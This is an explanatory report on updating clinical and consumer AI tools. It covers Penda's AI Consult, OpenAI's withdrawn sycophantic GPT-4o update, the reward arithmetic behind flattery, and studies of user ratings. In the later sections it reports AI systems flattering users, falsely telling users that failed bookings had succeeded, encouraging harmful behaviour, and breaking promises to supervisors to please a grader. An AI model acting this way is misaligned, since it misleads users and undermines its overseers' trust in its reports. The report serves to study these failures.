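Changing the prompt is usually the fastest way to improve a system. In AI Consult, this also changes the alert thresholds, because the prompt defines each colour and gives examples. Penda added examples of missing vital signs to the prompt so that they would trigger a red alert. But when Penda's engineers tested the first version, they found that too many instructions made the answers narrower and less accurate. In one reviewed case, the AI's advice reflected the wording of the prompt more than the patient's needs.

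Adding reference material takes longer because someone has to choose it, check it and keep it current. Penda put a summary of clinical guidelines into the second version's prompt, but clinicians still asked for Kenyan guidance on meningitis, heart attacks and dangerously high blood pressure. A larger collection would need a search system to find the right passage for each patient.

Although interface changes need programmers and more testing, and may require staff to work differently, they can achieve a great deal. The second version of Penda's tool used the same model, GPT-4o, as the first version had in its later months, but it checked every visit, while the first had advised on about half.

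Retraining is the slowest route, and Penda has not tried it. It needs many examples with reliable answers, so someone must first decide which of the clinicians' corrections are right. Replacing the model can be much quicker, since AI Consult works with any general language model, but it may change every answer at once. A stronger model is also not always better for this purpose. Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models because advice is of little use after the clinician has made a decision.

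Poursoltan and colleagues point out that the right response is sometimes to narrow the tool's use or withdraw it. For example, Penda could turn off AI Consult's verdicts on tests if they remain unrelated to errors.

### Limits from privacy and approval

Penda removes names, contact details and identity numbers before sending notes to the model. When its staff checked the notes for the 2025 study, they still found possible identifiers in about five of every 10,000. At 400,000 visits a year, that would be around 200 notes. The risk matters more for retraining than for prompt changes, because a developer may want thousands of records to retrain a model, while a prompt writer can fix a fault after reading a few cases inside the clinic.

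Consent also limits which data a company can use. The study excluded about 22% of otherwise eligible visits because the patient had not agreed to Penda's general consent form. Patients could withdraw their data until 15 days after the study period. By then Penda had anonymised it and could no longer tell whose it was. Removing identifiers also makes it harder to learn what happened to a patient. In the safety review of the first version, outside physicians judged anonymous records, so Penda's own team had to look up whether anyone had been harmed.

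Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so Penda presumably does not need the regulator's permission to change a prompt. Where such a tool counts as a medical device, a significant change can require a new approval, which may take far longer than making the change. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve some planned changes in advance, along with the method for testing them. Advance approval suits a revised alert threshold better than a new model with unpredictable faults.

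Trial evidence also goes out of date. The later trial tested a May 2025 version of GPT-4o with a controlled version of the prompt, and its results appeared about a year after the last patient enrolled. A clinic that has since changed the model cannot assume the results still apply, but if it waited for a new trial before every change, it would keep using old models.

### Why a fixed test must follow every change

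A clinic can check a change much sooner with a fixed test set, a collection of cases with agreed answers on which it runs every version of the tool. Using the same cases matters because the clinics see different patients each month. If red alerts fall in the month after an update, the new prompt may be causing the tool to miss problems, or the clinics may have seen fewer sick children.

A higher average score is not enough to justify releasing a new version, because it may fail cases the old one handled correctly. Suppose the old version handles 900 of 1,000 test cases correctly and the new one handles 920. The new version may have fixed 20 cases and broken none, or fixed 80 and broken 60. If the broken cases include infants with low oxygen, the clinic should not release the new version. OpenAI runs the same health tests on successive models and reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May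 2026, did substantially better than the version from March. A clinic switching models would still need to test its own cases, because a general test may not reflect which drugs its pharmacy stocks.

Whoever writes the prompt should not use test cases as examples in it, or the score will rise without the tool improving for new patients. When a new kind of error turns up, the clinic can add it to a separate part of the test and leave the original part unchanged for comparison. The clinic should also run each case several times, since a model's answers can vary.

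A changed tool also needs monitoring in use, because even a good test set would not have revealed the slow responses that Penda found by watching clinicians. Monitoring data need careful interpretation, since Poursoltan and colleagues warn that an AI tool can alter the results used to judge it. Among clinicians who saw AI Consult's alerts, the share of visits in which its first verdict was red fell from 45% to 35%. This fall alone could have meant that the AI had become less sensitive, but the share stayed between 45% and 50% among clinicians for whom the tool ran silently. This suggests that the clinicians who saw the alerts had learned to avoid the mistakes it flagged.

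## The ChatGPT update that learned from users' approval

Penda's engineers improved AI Consult by changing its prompt and screen, without retraining the underlying model. OpenAI regularly retrains the model behind ChatGPT, and in April 2025 it released a version trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This version flattered users and agreed with things it should have questioned, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. A bank or clinic that trains a system on its users' ratings, or uses those ratings to choose between systems, could have the same problem.

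### How a model learns from people's preferences

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with a language model that has already been trained to predict text and to imitate examples of good answers.

First, the model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. The developer collects many thousands of these choices.

The developer then trains a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The scores have to predict which answer people chose, according to the formula

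P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If A and B have the same score, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A leads by 1 point, the chance is 73%, and by 2 points, 88%. A high score means only that people tended to prefer answers of that kind, whether or not they were true. If people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher.

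Finally, the language model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If this went on without limit, the model could end up writing strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore train it to maximise

average score − β × drift

Drift is how far the model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily the developer penalises that movement.

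Thumbs-up ratings do not quite fit this method, because each user normally sees one answer and has nothing to compare it with. A developer can instead train the reward model to predict the rating itself. Han, Chen and colleagues tested this at Meta on a public dataset in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), and found that it lowered accuracy at predicting which of two answers people preferred by only about 3%. It is also harder to tell what a rating refers to, because a user who clicks thumbs-up after ten messages may be reacting to the last answer or to the whole conversation.

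### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published a first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in the week it withdrew the update, and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model at the time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules of behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been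 limiting sycophancy.

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, while in its second it said that each of the changes may have contributed. The thumbs ratings plausibly caused much of the flattery, but nobody outside the company can tell how much, because OpenAI published neither the weights of the signals nor a test of the same update without the ratings.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users and, according to the second account, was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT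 had 500 million weekly users at the time.

### Why the tests did not stop the launch

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the updated model's behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, experienced staff who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

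None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Despite a vague unease about the model, the company launched it because the metrics were good and users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used ChatGPT. The update had trained the model partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that includes them, whether its answers have improved or only become more flattering.

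The decision to launch may have looked more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine, and a company that stopped every launch because of a vague objection might release very little. But OpenAI could have tested the objection, for example by giving the old and new versions the same 200 messages from users with mistaken beliefs and counting how often each version agreed.

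OpenAI has since promised to treat behavioural problems, such as hallucination, deception and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results are good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates. These changes address the right weakness, but they don't specify how many testers must object, or how strongly, to outweigh good A/B results.

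### How a small weight on approval changes the answers

Suppose a user plans to put all her savings into a friend's restaurant and asks for an opinion. An honest reply explains the risk, and a flattering one praises her courage. The honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user approval. The flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total score is

main reward + w × approval

where w is the weight of approval. The honest reply leads by 0.2 on the main reward and trails by 0.5 on approval, so the flattering reply wins once w is above 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

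The penalty on drift determines how much this changes the model's behaviour. If training works perfectly and there are only these two replies, then

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(lead of the flattering reply / β)

The table assumes that the starting model flatters 10% of the time and that β is 0.1.

| Weight of approval | Total for honest reply | Total for flattering reply | Flattering replies after training |
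|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 6% |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 15% |

Even a weight below 0.4 therefore does some harm. At 0.3, the honest reply still scores higher, but the model flatters about four times as often as it would if approval had no weight. A weaker penalty on drift strengthens the effect. With a weight of 0.5 and β at 0.01, the model would flatter 94% of the time.

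The example also shows that testing each change alone can miss a problem that appears when changes are combined. Suppose that approval has a weight of 0.3 and that another change, made for a different reason, adds 0.1 to the flattering reply's score. The honest reply still scores higher with only the approval signal (0.92 to 0.87) or only the other change (0.8 to 0.7), but with both it scores lower (0.92 to 0.97).

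### Whether people approve of accurate answers

The example is based on the assumption that users prefer the flattering reply. In medicine, finance and law, it matters more whether they prefer the correct one.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 96 lay readers to judge answers to medical questions without telling them who had written each one. Some answers came from doctors on a telemedicine site, and the rest came from GPT-3, by then an old model. Four physicians had sorted the AI's answers into high and low accuracy. The readers judged 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 81% of the doctors' answers and 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers. On a five-point scale of trustworthiness, they gave the low-accuracy answers an average of 4.06, the doctors' answers 3.85 and the high-accuracy answers 4.26. They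 were about as inclined to follow the low-accuracy answers as the doctors' advice.

The readers' ratings rose slightly with accuracy, and "low accuracy" included answers that most of the physicians had marked only as doubtful. The doctors' answers were also often abrupt or badly typed, which may have lowered their ratings. This is a warning for a firm that learns from ratings, because a poor answer can be rated as highly as a good one if it is better written.

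A newer study is more encouraging. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot, five of which contained inaccurate advice. On average, about 75% of participants agreed that the accurate advice was accurate, and about 23% said the same of the inaccurate advice. On a seven-point scale, participants' trust was two points lower for inaccurate advice, and whether the chatbot sounded confident made little difference.

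In this study, averaging everyone's verdicts would have separated all the good advice from the bad. But the researchers had asked an AI to write inaccurate advice and judged its accuracy themselves, without a clinician, so the errors may have been more obvious than those a chatbot makes in normal use. A firm also usually has one rating of an answer, rarely 115, and that one can be wrong. In the study, 36% of participants accepted the wrong advice about a headache with disturbed vision, which can be a sign of something serious.

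Patients may also dislike correct advice because it differs from the care they are used to. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 100 adults in Bangalore, India, pairs of conversations in which two chatbots reached the same correct diagnosis. One chatbot then followed clinical guidelines, while the other recommended what local doctors often give, such as antibiotics for a cold or an injection for a tension headache. Most participants preferred the chatbot that overprescribed. Similarly, Penda's patients in Kenya were less likely to seek care elsewhere if they had received an inappropriate medicine.

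#### Finance and law

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) compared AI advisers with different personalities. Participants played investors with set preferences, discussed four shares with an adviser and ranked them. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The correlation averaged 0.26 with a cautious, conscientious adviser and 0.12 with a cheerful, extroverted one. But participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again, rating it 5.5 out of 7 compared with 4.9.

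The extroverted adviser tended to stress a share's good points and pass over serious drawbacks. The study used a small model and had only 31 participants in this part, so the gap in the quality of guidance may partly be chance. The participants' inability to recognise good advice is better supported, because in another part of the study they trusted two advisers about equally, even though the one that knew the investor's preferences led to better rankings.

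The evidence from law is about persuasion more than accuracy. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), lay people who did not know the source were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on lawyers'. The model's text was more complex, and readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. A client's willingness to follow advice does not establish which advice is right, though the result does not show that the lawyers' advice was better.

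Experts can see differences that lay people miss. For *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated several models' answers to the kind of questions patients ask. The physicians rated some models clearly higher than others on qualities such as accuracy and completeness. The lay people rated all the models favourably, with little difference between models. Fifteen raters are too few to measure the gap between the two groups precisely.

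### Training on simulated users and automated graders

Before OpenAI's update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in simulations that training on user feedback could produce behavior much worse than flattery (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models that simulated users. In one setting, the model had to make bookings, such as flights, with a tool that always failed. The simulated users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it. After training, the model often told them that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of booking.

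In another setting, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs. Some were gullible and approved when the chatbot encouraged the behaviour, while the rest wanted sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their messages and encourage them, while still responding properly to the others. At that rate, someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a gullible user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no deterioration.

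The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the results do not show how often this would happen with real people. But the problem in the booking example can occur even when users are not gullible. A bank customer who reads "your payment has gone through" has good reason to click thumbs-up and may not find out for days that the payment failed.

A firm might respond by dropping users' ratings and training on grades from a second model that applies an expert rubric. This would probably improve accuracy, but the model being trained can also learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, before any safety training.

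A model that tries to please its grader behaves like one that follows its developer's wishes as long as the grader and developer agree. To tell the two kinds of model apart, the researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents in which the grader and developer disagreed. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise.

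The late version broke its promise in 87% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap therefore grew from 16 percentage points early in training to 78 points late in training. There was a similar trend on average across 14 coding tests in which the grader preferred a different style of code from the users or the leadership.

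This evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the released o3 had further training, so it does not show that a customer-service model would behave this way. It does suggest that a firm should not rely on the same grader to both train and test a system. OpenAI's A/B test was a weak check on a model trained on thumbs-up ratings for much the same reason.

### What users' reactions are good for

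Meta's experiment with its chatbot, Meta AI, is the best evidence that training on user reactions can work. Users can add a heart to a message, and about one message in 1,000 gets one. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, whose weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions.

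| Weight of hearts in training | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The method worked as intended. The reward model's scores also correlated closely with the number of hearts that ten earlier versions of the chatbot had received, so a developer could use the model to predict users' reactions before launching a new version. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week, which suggests that hearts reflect more than a passing mood.

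The gain is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128, and helpfulness fell by 16% in the version with the most weight on hearts. That version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, because users often add a heart when they say goodbye. In one case it repeated "bye" again and again to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts ended their replies with a question about half as often as the original. Many of those questions were probably polite offers of more help, but a clinic would not want training to make its system ask fewer questions, since AI drafts already tend to leave out questions that a clinician would ask.

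The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. It sometimes scored justified refusals lower as well, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal. A bank's chatbot could lose points in the same way for correctly passing a question about pensions to an adviser.

Negative reactions can reveal faults that tests miss. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that offline tests did not catch the problem with the April update, but users complained that the model had become obsequious. OpenAI was watching early feedback and acted within three days of completing the release. The same kind of information that may have helped cause the fault also helped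 reveal it, because people read the complaints and worked out what they meant, whereas training simply pushes the model towards whatever earns approval. Complaints can still miss this kind of fault, since users who enjoy the flattery will not report it.

### What a bank, clinic or law firm can learn from ratings

Few such firms train their own models, but many choose between models or prompts. A firm that keeps whichever version users rate highest is also selecting for their approval. Users can't answer the questions that need an expert's label.

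| Firm | Users can judge | Experts must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Whether the reply was clear, quick and free of jargon | Whether the fees are right, the risks are stated and the product suits the customer |
| Clinic | Whether the message was kind and the instructions easy to follow | Whether the diagnosis, dose and urgency are right and no question is missing |
| Law firm | Whether the letter was readable and the next step clear | Whether the cases exist and support the point, and whether the deadline is right |

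Users know some facts better than any expert. A patient can report that a clinical note lists the wrong allergy, and a customer can report that a refund never arrived. These corrections are valuable, but the firm should still check them against its records before training a model on them.

Tone can also affect substance. The extroverted financial adviser shows that a cheerful style can displace bad news. "It's probably nothing, but see a doctor if it gets worse" is more reassuring than "see a doctor today", and a patient may prefer it for that reason. When a firm changes the tone because of ratings, experts should compare a sample of old and new answers to check that the warnings are still there and just as strong.

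The firm can also count users' approval only for answers that already score well on helpfulness, which is safer than adding the two scores together. Han and colleagues suggest this rule but did not test it. In the restaurant example, a minimum score of 0.7 on the main reward would exclude the flattering reply, whatever weight approval had. In a regulated firm, experts' verdicts on accuracy and safety should set that minimum. The rule fails if an answer with an error still scores above the minimum, so experts still need to check some of the answers that pass, including ones that users liked.

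A firm can test for sycophancy by asking the same question twice, with the user favoring opposite answers. For example, one customer writes that she is sure she should move her pension, and another with identical finances is sure she should not. If the system agrees with both, it is following the customer's opinion. The test is easy to repeat after each update, and it doesn't depend on whether users liked the answers.

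Raghunath and colleagues' findings suggest a good way to divide the work between experts and users. In the second part of their study, they showed 100 new participants the overprescribing chatbot and one that followed the guidelines but added a short explanation, for instance that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not the common cold. Preferences shifted towards the correct advice among both more and less educated participants. A clinic's physicians could decide that a cold does not need antibiotics, write several accurate explanations, and use patients' ratings to choose among them.
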